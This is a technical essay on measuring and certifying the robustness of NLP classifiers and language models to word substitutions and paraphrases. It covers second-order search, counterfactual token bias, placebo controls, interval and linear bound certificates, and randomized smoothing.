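A classifier can flip on fewer sentence–word pairs than another and still have more sentences that at least one swap flips. On the MR test sentences, the estimated ρ is 77.2% for BERT-base and 72.7% for DistilBERT, so fewer pairs flip BERT's prediction. But SP-Attack succeeded against DistilBERT on 73.2% of sentences, 20 percentage points lower than against BERT. Part of this difference may come from the attack's similarity filter and its short list of words.

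Those values of ρ are upper bounds because they come from a faster method that can miss flips, and each missed flip raises ρ. The method uses gradients to guess the most promising replacements, tests those first, and stops after a run of failures. On the training sentences, it gave 91.5% for AG and 86.4% for MR, slightly above the exact values. Its estimate for SST-2, the dataset used in the second-order search, is 74.7%, so the average κ there is at least 25%.

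### The average effect of a demographic swap

In the second half of their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues fix both words of the swap and average its effect over generated neighbors. They chose pairs such as "he" and "she", where a difference in score may reveal a bias. Their measure, counterfactual token bias, is

B = the mean of q(x ⊕ p) − q(x) over every x in the neighborhood of the test sentences,

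where q is the classifier's probability that a sentence is positive. For the swap from "actor" to "actress", B = 0.03 would mean that reviews score three percentage points higher on average with "actress". A shift counts whether or not it flips the label.

They tested an LSTM that labeled 82.9% of reviews correctly. To make the task hard, they kept only the test sentences whose score moved by less than 0.005 when a given pair of words was swapped, so that the original sentences would show almost no bias. This left 34 sentences across all the gender pairs, including five for "he" and "she" and two for "actor" and "actress". Changing up to three words in each sentence produced 2,317,635 neighbors in total.

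Most of the pairs then had a clearly positive B, so the classifier's predictions tended to favor the female word. The unfiltered test set showed the same tendency. For "actor" and "actress", B was negative on the two original sentences and positive on their 141,780 neighbors. The positive B was small when only one word could change and grew as the limit rose to three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that two sentences were too few to measure the bias and that the neighbors revealed it.

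A small shift was enough to change the sign, because the filter had already restricted the original average to between −0.005 and 0.005. The 141,780 sentences are all variants of the same two reviews and share most of their words, so they carry much less information than 141,780 separate reviews would. Reporting B separately for each original review would show whether the result depends on one of them.

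The growth of B may be partly an effect of the probability scale. The filter favors sentences with scores near 0 or 1, and changing a few words often brings those scores closer to 0.5, where the same log-odds shift changes the probability more.

One of the published examples shows this. The classifier rated a complaint about a film with "a lead actor who is out of their depth" 95% negative, or 94% negative with "actress". With "their" changed to "creative", it rated the sentence 56% negative with "actor" and 55% positive with "actress". The shift in probability grows from about 1 point to 11, but the shift in log-odds grows only from about 0.2 to 0.4. The 0.2 is very approximate because the printed scores are rounded. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities would remove most of the scale effect.

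The swap from "gay" to "straight" gave a negative B on the full test set, meaning that the LSTM rated reviews lower with "straight". This surprised Zhang and colleagues, since earlier work had found toxicity classifiers biased against "gay". The cause was in the training data:

| Word | Negative training examples | Positive training examples |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 37 | 20 |
| straight | 71 | 18 |

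Many of the negative examples use the phrase "straight to video", a common insult for a film that seems unfit for cinemas. The classifier had learned to treat "straight" as negative, even where the word described a person. The shift is a flaw in the classifier, but it isn't evidence of an attitude toward straight people, because B measures the effect of a word across all its senses.

### Whether the neighborhood adds a bias of its own

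Zhang and colleagues state that generating neighbors introduces no additional bias. They argue that a language model may well write stereotyped sentences around the word "he", but these affect the scores before and after the swap in the same way, and B uses only the difference between the two. The generator also has no information about the classifier's task, so it could hardly widen that difference.

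This is correct for a classifier that treats the two words identically, because every difference is then zero and B is zero for any choice of sentences. But if the effect of the swap depends on context, B depends on which contexts the generator produces. Suppose replacing "he" with "she" raises the score by 0.10 in reviews of romances and lowers it by 0.10 in reviews of action films. For the same classifier, B is +0.06 if 80% of the neighbors are about romances and the rest are about action films, but −0.06 if only 20% are about romances.

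The generator can do this without any information about the classifier. It only has to produce more sentences about some subjects than others, and it picks proposals that fit "he" when the original sentence contains "he". One check would be to start from sentences containing "she", generate their neighbors, and swap in the other direction. If the mix of contexts doesn't matter, B should change sign but stay the same size. Another check would be to use a second language model. The published results are somewhat reassuring because, on the full test set, most gender pairs had a positive B both with and without generated sentences.

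Opposite shifts can also cancel out. With equal numbers of romances and action films, B would be zero even though the swap moved every score by 0.10. Klein avoids this by reporting both the signed average of the shifts and their average size. In one experiment, linear probes scored the service in restaurant reviews from a language model's internal numbers, and the edits changed only the opinion of the food. For probes trained on data where the two opinions were uncorrelated, the median signed shift was 0.07 of the gap between good and bad service, and the median absolute shift was 0.25 of that gap.

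### Placebo edits

Even an accurate B needs a control, like *Counter-GAP*'s swaps of names within a gender. Zhang and colleagues report no control, so swapping "actor" for "actress" may shift predictions no more than swapping unrelated pairs of words does.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, generalize this control by pairing each demographic edit with a placebo edit, a paraphrase that should leave the answer unchanged. They tested it on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where the patient's gender was relevant. One demographic edit swapped all the gendered words. For the placebo, GPT-5.2 paraphrased a random sentence, changing about the same share of the text.

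| Model (both based on DeepSeek-R1) | Answers changed by gender edit | Answers changed by placebo | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Compared with the placebo, the smaller model shows no sign that gender matters more than wording. Without that comparison, the 14.9% result would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The larger model seems to respond to gender, but only slightly.

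The placebo has to change as much text as the edit being tested. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a Llama model changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the text and 14% when they altered 60%. With a smaller placebo, a large edit would look harmful just because it changes more text.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study of medical triage that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Of 120 comparisons with matched placebos, only five were significant, all for exaggerated, colorful language on the smaller of two models. The study used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed modest effects, but not large ones. When the researchers swapped the gendered words and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers.

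The same method did detect gender bias in a larger test, in which models decided whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. For Qwen3-32B, rewriting a man's biography as a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, averaged over 4,472 biographies and both directions of the edit. But the gender edit flipped just 0.7 percentage points more answers than the placebo, because the model's log-odds were usually so far from zero that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. Counting flips alone would have made this bias look negligible, so it is worth reporting average shifts too.

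Klein found a larger gap between gender and placebo edits. For probes that distinguish surgeons from nurses, gender edits moved scores by 0.09 to 0.42 of the distance between the two occupations. Across all Klein's experiments, replacing neutral words with synonyms moved scores by a median of 0.01 to 0.06. But the training data for the surgeon-nurse probes had a strong built-in correlation between gender and occupation. Some placebo edits were also smaller than the edits they were meant to check, which would exaggerate the gap.

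In a gender-swap test, a placebo shows whether an effect comes from gender or from wording in general. A synonym test looks for sensitivity to wording in general, so the placebo rate is itself a result. An 8-billion-parameter model that changes 14.1% of its diagnoses after a light paraphrase has failed such a test, provided that the paraphrases preserved the meaning. If some didn't, the placebo rate is too high, and comparing gender swaps against it may hide real demographic effects.

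### Flip rates in language models

Recent studies of language models often report only the change in accuracy, which can hide most of the flips. If an edit turns a share a of the answers from right to wrong and a share b from wrong to right, accuracy changes by b − a, but a + b of the answers have switched. In an example from *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes a software tool for making such edits, exchanging easily confused words left accuracy almost unchanged on every model tested but changed around fifty answers on each.

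*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the changes question by question. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question from four benchmarks on factual knowledge and mathematics, and two automatic filters removed those whose meaning had changed. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark, had exactly the same meaning. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that a model's answers would vary only with the wording.

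Across 13 models, average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across the paraphrases, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases produced conflicting results. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's majority-vote accuracy was only 2.3 points below its original accuracy, but the majority result differed from the original on 21.8% of the questions, and 39.8% of the sets contained a conflict.

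The share of sets with a conflict resembles a second-order success rate, because one disagreement is enough to count a set and each extra paraphrase adds another chance of disagreement. The share therefore can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases. The 21.8% is closer to a measure of frequency.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, include two stronger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They applied four groups of edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the drop in accuracy for the worst edit in each group. These are the averages, in percentage points:

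| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Symbols or spaces around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may understate its ability. Misspellings hurt Claude's performance far more than synonyms did.

Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in answer correctness into a part due to question difficulty and a part due to wording. If a model answers a question correctly in a share r of its wordings, the variance for that question is r(1 − r), and two wordings picked at random give different results with probability 2r(1 − r). The average flip rate between two wordings is therefore twice the variance due to wording.

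They found that wording accounts for up to half of a model's total variance. For a model with 80% accuracy, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If half of that came from wording, the model would get one of two random versions of a question right and the other wrong 16% of the time. This is an upper bound for models that sample their answers, since each version ran only once and some of the disagreement may be chance.

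Synonyms appear much more harmful in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had a language model replace words throughout the questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested 23 models. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average, compared with 1.6 points for changes in sentence structure. GPT-5-mini fell from 80.0% to 70.7%.

Some of that drop probably comes from damaged questions. In the example Kostić and colleagues print, the correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might also hesitate over the new wording. The much smaller effect of paraphrases on Claude Opus 4.5, where only the question was reworded, also suggests that damaged questions explain some of the drop.

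The highest flip rates come from Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, who made even smaller edits to 677 math word problems from the benchmark GSM8K. They either changed the characters' names or rewrote numbers, as in "5 dollars" for "$5". These are the shares of problems on which three small open models went from a right answer to a wrong one:

| Model | New names | Rewritten numbers | Overall |
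|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Faghih and colleagues, who also tested Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. In their tests, the model's accuracy fell 6.4 points, from 77.8% on the original questions to an average of 71.4% across the different wordings. If the model also started at 77.8% in the other study, at most 22.2% of the problems could have gone from wrong to right. Since 33.5% went from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen by at least 11.3 points, even though that study made lighter edits. Differences in the prompts or in how each program extracted the final answer might explain the gap.

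All of these studies start from benchmark items, so they are first-order measurements, and the newest models they test date from 2025. If a model saw a published question and its answer during training, it has an advantage on the original wording, so the fall in accuracy after an edit may partly reflect lost memorization. A second-order version would first change what the question asks and then compare two wordings of the new question, neither of which would be familiar to the model.

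## What a robustness certificate says about sentences outside the test set

A certificate usually covers only one sentence and its allowed substitutions. This is why Zhang and colleagues could find vulnerable sentences near 77.5% to 96.2% of the test sentences for networks trained so that their robustness could be certified.

### Bounding every version of a sentence at once

Jia and colleagues compute certificates by interval bound propagation, which runs the classifier once on ranges of numbers. Each range is wide enough to include every value that an allowed version of the sentence could produce.

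In the linear classifier from the earlier example, "film" adds 0.1 to the score and "movie" subtracts 0.3, so a position where either word may appear contributes between −0.3 and 0.1. The other words in "a deep and meaningful film" add 2.1, so the total lies between 1.8 and 2.2. The whole range is above zero, so the sentence gets a certificate. In "a deep and overlong film", the other words add only 0.2. The total lies between −0.1 and 0.3, which includes scores for both labels, so the sentence gets no certificate.

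Each additional word that can be swapped adds one more range to the sum. Suppose the synonym list also allows "profound" for "deep", and "profound" has a weight of zero. The first sentence then has four versions, whose scores all lie between 0.9 and 2.2. For the earlier sentence with 3.5 billion versions, the method adds up only ten ranges.

A neural network takes a few more steps:

1. **Draw a box around the word vectors.** For each position in the sentence and each coordinate of the vector, take the smallest and largest values among the original word and its allowed replacements.
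2. **Carry the box through each weighted sum.** A unit in the network computes Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + b, where each xⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. The sum is largest when positive weights meet the upper ends and negative weights meet the lower ends. The result is the range μ ± r, where μ = Σⱼ aⱼ(lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b and r = Σⱼ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ)/2.
3. **Carry the ranges through the other operations.** For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, apply it to both ends. An LSTM also multiplies uncertain numbers together, so the method computes the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and largest.
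4. **Check the final score.** If even the worst end of its range gives the correct label, the sentence gets a certificate.

The method is sound, meaning it never certifies a sentence that some allowed substitution would flip. But it can fail to certify a sentence that has no flips, because the computed ranges may include values that no version of the sentence produces. Suppose the vector for "film" is (1, 0), the vector for "movie" is (0, 1), and the score is the sum of the two coordinates minus 0.5. Both words score 0.5. But the smallest box around the two vectors also contains (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the computed range runs from −0.5 to 1.5, which crosses zero, and the method can't certify the sentence. This slack can grow from one layer to the next, especially in LSTMs, because of their long chain of computations.

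### Training on the bound

For a convolutional network with ordinary training, the ranges were so wide that Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of film reviews. They therefore made the bound part of the training. For each training example, the network minimizes

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × worst-case loss,

where the worst-case loss is the upper end of the range for the loss, and κ sets how much weight it gets. Lowering the worst-case loss makes the network less sensitive to the listed substitutions and also makes the computed ranges tighter.

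The boxes start at zero size and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by 5 points. The network also learns to transform the GloVe vectors before the boxes are drawn, so that each group of synonyms fits a box more closely. Without this step, certified accuracy on the development reviews never rose above 52.2%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

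These are the 2019 results on 1,000 random IMDB test reviews:

| Network | Training | Correct after Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | with randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional | on the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Bag of words | on the bound | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | on the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |

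The share of reviews that a network labels correctly in every allowed version lies between the last two columns. The attack's column is an upper limit because the attack can miss flips, and certified accuracy is a lower limit because the bound can fail to certify reviews that are robust. The limits are 0.8 percentage points apart for the convolutional network trained on the bound. They are 35 points apart for the network trained with randomly altered reviews, so we can't tell whether that network is fairly robust or hardly robust at all.

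The tradeoff was the drop in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the bag-of-words model's accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and its certified accuracy was 72.7%.

After robust training, the Genetic attack either flipped a review by changing a couple of words or failed altogether. Training on the bound had almost eliminated flips that needed many substitutions, but not those that needed one or two. A second-order search looks for flips that need only one swap, the kind this training is worst at removing.

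### Linear bounds and the limit of six substitutions

The robustly trained Transformer in the 2021 experiment used a different method, which Xu, Shi and colleagues described in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). This method bounds the value of each unit in the network from below and above with two linear functions of the input.

Unlike plain ranges, linear bounds record how a number depends on earlier ones. Suppose a later layer subtracts a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself. The answer is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and returns a range from −1 to 1, whereas with linear bounds the copies cancel.

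Nonlinear operations need an approximation. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, for example, the output lies between z and 0.75(z + 1). Xu and colleagues can carry such bounds forward from the words to the output. They can also work backward from the output, replacing each layer with its bounds in terms of earlier layers until only the word vectors are left. They prove that the backward bounds hold for every allowed input. Their software derives the bounds automatically from the network's structure, much as other software derives gradients, which made the method practical for Transformers.

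The final lower bound is a sum with one term per word, so a program can minimize it over the actual words on the list. This avoids the corners of the box that contain no word. In the example with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), both words give 0.5, so the sentence is certified.

It also makes it easy to limit the number of substitutions. Xu and colleagues use dynamic programming to go through the sentence word by word, recording the lowest total possible with no substitutions so far, with one, with two, and so on. Each word either stays the same or uses one more substitution. In the linear example, replacing "deep" with "profound" lowers the score by 0.9, and replacing "film" with "movie" lowers it by 0.4. The worst score for "a deep and meaningful film" is therefore 1.3 with one substitution and 0.9 with two.

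The limit for the Transformer in the 2021 experiment was six substitutions. The guarantee holds only for sentences that get a certificate.

### Why the search and the proofs don't conflict

A sound robustness certificate for a sentence guarantees that the classifier's prediction stays the same under every word swap the certificate covers. If a swap changes the prediction, the sentence can't have a sound certificate that covers that swap. The second-order search finds sentences of this kind, so its results don't contradict any sound certificate.

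Anyone who has run a second-order search can test a certifier's code with little extra work by running it on the vulnerable sentences the search found. If the certifier issues a certificate for any of them, either its code has a bug or the search and the certifier use different synonym lists.

Jia and colleagues apply their language model filter to the synonym list when they compute certificates, but not during training. The filter might well exclude "engage" as a replacement for "engaging" in "an engaging look". The sentence could then have a valid certificate even though that swap flips its label.

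The search shows that a network certified on the test set isn't necessarily robust to these synonyms on other sentences. The 2021 paper invites the opposite conclusion by calling the robust networks "provably robust to these synonyms on the test set". That description is too strong even for the test set, because only the certified sentences have a proof. The highest certified share in the 2019 IMDB experiment was 74.2%, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a certified share for their own networks.

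The attack results show that not every sentence had a certificate. The Genetic attack, which takes its replacements from the list, succeeded on 23% of the sentences for the robust convolutional network, so those sentences can't have certificates that cover the substitutions it made. The rate for the Transformer was 56%, although some of those attacks may have used more than six substitutions.

### What certified accuracy says about new sentences

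A certificate for one sentence is a mathematical proof, so it holds regardless of the size of the test set or how the classifier performs on other sentences.

Certified accuracy is the share of test sentences that are correctly labeled and have a certificate, and it estimates the same share for new sentences from the same source. In the 2019 experiment, 742 of 1,000 random test reviews met both conditions. The standard error is √(0.742 × 0.258 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, so at the 95% level we can expect between 71.5% and 76.9% of new reviews to meet them too, provided they come from the same distribution as the test reviews. These can include reviews of unfamiliar films, since the films in the test set didn't appear in the training data. But the estimate doesn't show which new reviews will have certificates.

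Certified accuracy on a test set does not guarantee anything about edited sentences or sentences from another source. The second-order search selects sentences because their labels flip, so they are far from a random sample. The same classifier can have a certified accuracy of 74% and a second-order success rate of 96%, because certified accuracy measures how many test sentences have a proof of robustness, while the search only has to find one failure among hundreds or thousands of neighbors.

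Less deliberate changes can also reduce robustness. In the earlier test, an image network with certified training lost most of its robustness when the digits were on a gray background. Certified accuracy may drop less when the new text is more like the old, but this has to be measured on the new text.

If 90% of incoming reviews still come from the old source and the rest come from a new one, about 0.9 × 74.2%, or 67%, of the total should be correctly labeled and certifiable even if every review from the new source fails. This estimate doesn't help if someone chooses the inputs to cause errors, because the share from the old source could then be zero.

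### Certifying each sentence as it arrives

One way around the problem is to compute a certificate for every sentence the classifier receives. With interval bounds, Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the Genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews. Any vulnerable sentence found by a second-order search would then fail to get a certificate for the swap that flips its label, and the user would know not to rely on that label. The network still needs robust training, because an ordinary one would get almost no certificates.

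Nobody has labeled the incoming sentence, so the program can only certify that the model gives every allowed version the same label as the sentence itself. That label may be wrong, whereas certified accuracy counts only sentences that the model labels correctly.

Roughly one correct prediction in twelve would also lack a certificate, since the robust convolutional network labeled about 81% of reviews correctly and had certificates for 74.2%. Swapping words does change the label for some of those reviews, and for the others the bound is too loose to prove that it can't.

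If an attacker may have altered the sentence before it arrived, the certificate covers the original sentence only if the list also allows each substitution in reverse. The list in the 2019 paper doesn't guarantee this, because it is based on each word's eight nearest neighbors, and one word can be among another's eight nearest without the reverse being true. Adding the missing reverse pairs would fix this part of the problem, but it would make the boxes larger and result in fewer certificates. The language model filter would need a similar change, because whether it allows a replacement depends on the sentence the replacement appears in.

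Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, tried certifying inputs to image networks as they arrived. For each image, they searched for the largest change in pixel values that provably left the label the same, and rejected the image if that change was too small. On one network for handwritten digits, a suitable threshold rejected 75% of the ordinary images the network misclassified and at least 95% of the adversarial images of each type tried. It rejected only 3% of the correctly classified ones.

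These figures come from about 100 images of each kind, and the method worked less well on a network for color photographs that was only 74% accurate. On that network, correctly classified images were almost indistinguishable from one type of adversarial image. Still, the digit results suggest that a missing certificate can be a useful warning that the label is wrong, not just unstable. This may also be true for text, since most of the errors that the Genetic attack caused in the robust convolutional network were on reviews the network had been unsure about.

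Exact verification was too slow for routine use. Each check took 11 seconds on a network with only 100 neurons, and finding the distance for one image takes about nine checks. An approximate method took less than a second per check. On that small network, its nonzero distances were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones.

### Recent work on growth bounds

The term "certified" has become less reliable in some recent papers. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, train networks to have small slopes, using a matrix of upper limits on how fast each output can change with each input. These limits hold for every input in the domain, so we could in principle use them to draw conclusions about sentences outside the test set. One pass through the IMDB data took 25 seconds for an LSTM trained this way, compared with almost five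 minutes with interval bounds.

The paper reports "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this is the network's accuracy on 1,000 random test reviews under an attack called PSO. PSO searches for a combination of substitutions that changes the label and can miss one that exists, so 84.3% is an upper limit on the share of reviews that are robust. The results under the Genetic attack are upper limits for the same reason, whereas a certified accuracy would be a lower limit.

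The follow-up by Bouri and colleagues, which adds the limits on curvature described earlier, has the same problem, since its "90.7% certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics, is also accuracy under PSO. This time, the 1,000 test questions were all ones the network had labeled correctly before the attack. The network labels 63.3% of all questions correctly, so under attack it would get about 57% of all questions right (0.907 × 63.3%).

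The follow-up compares its 90.7% with 67.3% for the earlier method and reports a gain of 23.4 points. But the 67.3% also appears in the 2025 paper, which describes its test questions as a random sample and doesn't mention removing those that the network got wrong. If none were removed, the fair comparison is between 57% and 67%, and the new method did worse than the old one on this test.

### Certificates from majority votes

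Other recent certifiers use randomized smoothing, which can work with large language models because it needs only their answers. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If a few changed words can affect only a small share of the copies, they can't overturn a clear majority.

The certificate applies to the voting classifier, not to the model that labels the copies. It holds with a chosen confidence, usually 95%, because a program can't try every possible set of random changes and has to estimate the vote from a sample. Its strength is given as a certified radius, the number of words that can change without changing the label.

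*CluCERT* used this approach with GPT-3.5 as the underlying model (the Vicuna tests mentioned earlier measured resistance to attacks, not certificates). A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes the copies by keeping some of these words and replacing the rest with synonyms, and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. The average certified radius over the 2,000 random examples per dataset was 1.58 words on SST-2 and 3.51 on AG News.

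The calculation depends on how likely a changed word is to be among those that a copy keeps. If a text has n words, each copy keeps s of them, and an attacker changes d, the chance that at least one changed word is kept is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With ten words, three of them kept, and one changed, Δ is 0.3. For two labels, the certificate requires p − γΔ > 0.5, where p is the winning label's share of the vote. The factor γ is the highest chance that the model's answer changes when a copy does keep a changed word. In the worst case γ is 1, and the winning label needs more than 80% of the vote.

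Nobody knows the true γ for GPT-3.5, so *CluCERT* replaces it with p, assuming that the model's answer is approximately independent of whether the copy keeps a changed word. In this example, that lowers the required share from 80% to about 71%. The certificates are only as reliable as this assumption, and the 95% confidence level doesn't account for the assumption being wrong. They also apply to the shortened text, so the radius doesn't cover the case where changing a word in the original could change which words the language model keeps.

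Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, avoid these two problems by deleting words at random. Their certificates also cover inserted and deleted words, whereas inserting a single word is enough to take a text outside a certificate for substitutions. If each word is deleted with probability q, and the winning label leads the runner-up by a share m of the vote, the certified radius is

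r = log((2 − m)/2) / log q, rounded down.

With q = 0.9, a vote of 70% to 30% gives a radius of 2 words, and a unanimous vote gives only 6. The program estimates the two vote shares conservatively from 4,000 copies of each text, so that the certificate holds with 95% confidence.

Huang and colleagues report results for complete test sets, with the language model RoBERTa labeling the copies:

| Dataset | Texts | Average length | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius |
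|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 7,600 | 38 words | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 words |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 231 words | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 words |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 7,202 | 385 words | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 words |

These certificates also apply to some sentences outside the test set, because they cover changes to any word, not just substitutions from a synonym list. Suppose the voting classifier provably gives the same label to every text within r edits of the test sentence x₀. If a neighbor x differs from x₀ in at most r − 1 words, then x and x ⊕ p are both within r edits of x₀, since the swap changes only one more word. Both therefore have the same label as x₀, so no such swap can flip the label of x.

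A median radius of 2 means that at least half of the IMDB reviews have no vulnerable sentence within one word swap, with 95% confidence for each review. This limited form of second-order robustness holds for every possible swap, whereas the 2021 search tried only one per sentence. Ruling out vulnerable sentences in the neighborhoods that Zhang and colleagues searched would require a radius of 3 for k = 2 and 7 for k = 6.

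A large radius is not always desirable. Changing one word in a 231-word review rarely reverses its meaning, so the label should usually stay the same. In a short SST-2 sentence, the label often should change. A certificate with a radius of one word for "a good film" would prove that the classifier also labels "a bad film" positive.

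## What it would take for a classifier to pass

Whether a useful text classifier can have second-order robustness depends on which words the test treats as interchangeable. No useful image classifier can have it for small changes to an image, because some images will always lie next to the decision boundary, where a tiny change flips the label.

### The decision boundary

Suppose a network labels one image as a 2 and another as a 3, and someone gradually blends the first into the second. The label has to change somewhere along the way. The images just before and just after that point look the same to us but get different labels. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, conclude that no network can be robust at every point unless it is degenerate, for example because it gives every image the same label. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of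 Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, extend this conclusion to other changes, such as brightening the whole image or covering part of it with a black square.

This objection is too strong for the black square. A network could ignore the nine pixels under a 3 × 3 square and still identify the digit from the rest. The square would then never affect the label, even for images at the decision boundary. The objection applies only to changes that a network can't ignore without losing information it needs.

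A classifier can usually ignore a single word swap with little loss. If "film" and "movie" have the same vector, every later computation is the same for both words, so swapping them never changes the label. In the linear example, the two weights become equal and the strip of vulnerable sentences disappears, although the decision boundary remains. The classifier can no longer tell "film" from "movie", but a sentiment classifier hardly needs that distinction.

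### Why a whole synonym list is different

Now suppose that no swap on the synonym list may change the label of any sentence. If the list links w₀ to w₁, w₁ to w₂, and so on up to wₘ, then

f(a w₀ film) = f(a w₁ film) = … = f(a wₘ film).

The label has to be the same at both ends of a chain of swaps, however long the chain is. Jia and colleagues found that such chains join 19,122 of 50,000 words, including "good" and "bad". A classifier whose label never changed under any swap on the list would have to give "a good film" and "a bad film" the same label.

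Second-order robustness is a narrower requirement because it covers only natural sentences near the test sentences, but the same problem can still arise. Every sentence in the chain differs from "a good film" by at most one word. If they all sound natural, a classifier that labels both ends correctly must flip somewhere in between, and the sentence where it flips counts as vulnerable. A perfect classifier could therefore fail the test because of a flaw in the list. It would avoid this only if some sentence in the chain were too odd to count as natural.

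A fair test must therefore either remove the bad pairs from the list or count only the flips that people confirm as errors. Of the 30,878 words outside the large group, 24,389 have no listed neighbors, so they need no repair. The other 6,489 fall into smaller groups, which someone could read through to check that each is safe to merge.

### Three weaker goals

Researchers working on global robustness have proposed three ways to relax the requirement near the boundary. Their definitions are for numerical inputs, but each has a counterpart for a word swap. Let s(x) be the log-odds of a positive label, so the label changes when s(x) crosses zero. In the linear example, replacing "film" with "movie" lowers s(x) by 0.4.

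| Goal | Requirement for every sentence x | Linear example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded change | s(x ⊕ p) and s(x) differ by less than ε | holds for any ε above 0.4 |
| Abstention | the labels agree, or the classifier gives no answer for at least one version | holds if it gives no answer when s(x) is between −0.2 and 0.2 |
| Confidence threshold | if s(x) is at least δ away from zero, the swap doesn't flip the label | holds for any δ above 0.4 |

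Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their definition of robustness requires the network's confidence in each label to differ by less than ε between any two inputs in a region that are at most δ apart. Labels can still flip, but only where the network is unsure. If the scores are probabilities and ε is 0.05, both versions of a flipped sentence must score between 0.45 and 0.55.

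One vulnerable sentence is enough to show that a given ε is too small. Replacing "film" with "movie" in "a short and moving film" changed the probability by about 0.43, so the classifier can't meet this goal for any smaller ε.

**Abstention.** Leino and colleagues let the network answer "don't know". Two inputs within ε of each other may not have different labels, but either of them may have no label. To decide when to answer, they first compute a limit Kᵢ on how fast the score for each label i can change as the input moves. They get this limit by multiplying together the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If label j has the highest score yⱼ, the network answers only if

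yⱼ > yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε for every other label i.

The right-hand side allows for the worst case within a distance of ε, where the leading label's score falls as far as possible and the competing label's score rises as far as possible.

They also prove that protecting a radius of ε/2 around each input is enough. Suppose two inputs are ε apart and the network labels both. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so its label must match both of theirs, which means their labels are the same. This is why a band from −0.2 to 0.2 is enough in the linear example, although the swap moves the score by 0.4.

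The proof also applies to word swaps. The network can compute a score for the vector halfway between "film" and "movie", even though no sentence lies halfway between "a short film" and "a short movie". If ε is at least the distance between the two word vectors, the guarantee covers the swap in every sentence, including untested ones.

A much simpler method for one swap is to run the classifier on both versions of the sentence and give no answer if the labels differ. This works with any classifier and needs no limits on slopes. Checking every single-word swap in a 20-word sentence, with eight replacements per word, would take 160 extra runs.

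Either method would pass a second-order test if a missing answer doesn't count as a flip, but so would a classifier that never answered. Anyone running a test that allows abstention therefore has to report how many ordinary reviews the classifier declines to label and how accurate it is on the rest. Leino and colleagues discourage unnecessary abstention by treating "don't know" as a wrong answer during training. On handwritten digits, their network gave correct answers for 63% of the images with a guarantee that the answer would stay the same under changes of total length up to 1.58. Comparable figures for text would depend on how often real reviews flip under the listed swaps, which Zhang and colleagues don't report for their unedited test sentences.

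Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen require a network to be robust only on inputs where its confidence is at least δ, and they look for the smallest δ for which it is. They define confidence as the leading label's score minus the next highest score. With two labels, this is the absolute value of the log-odds.

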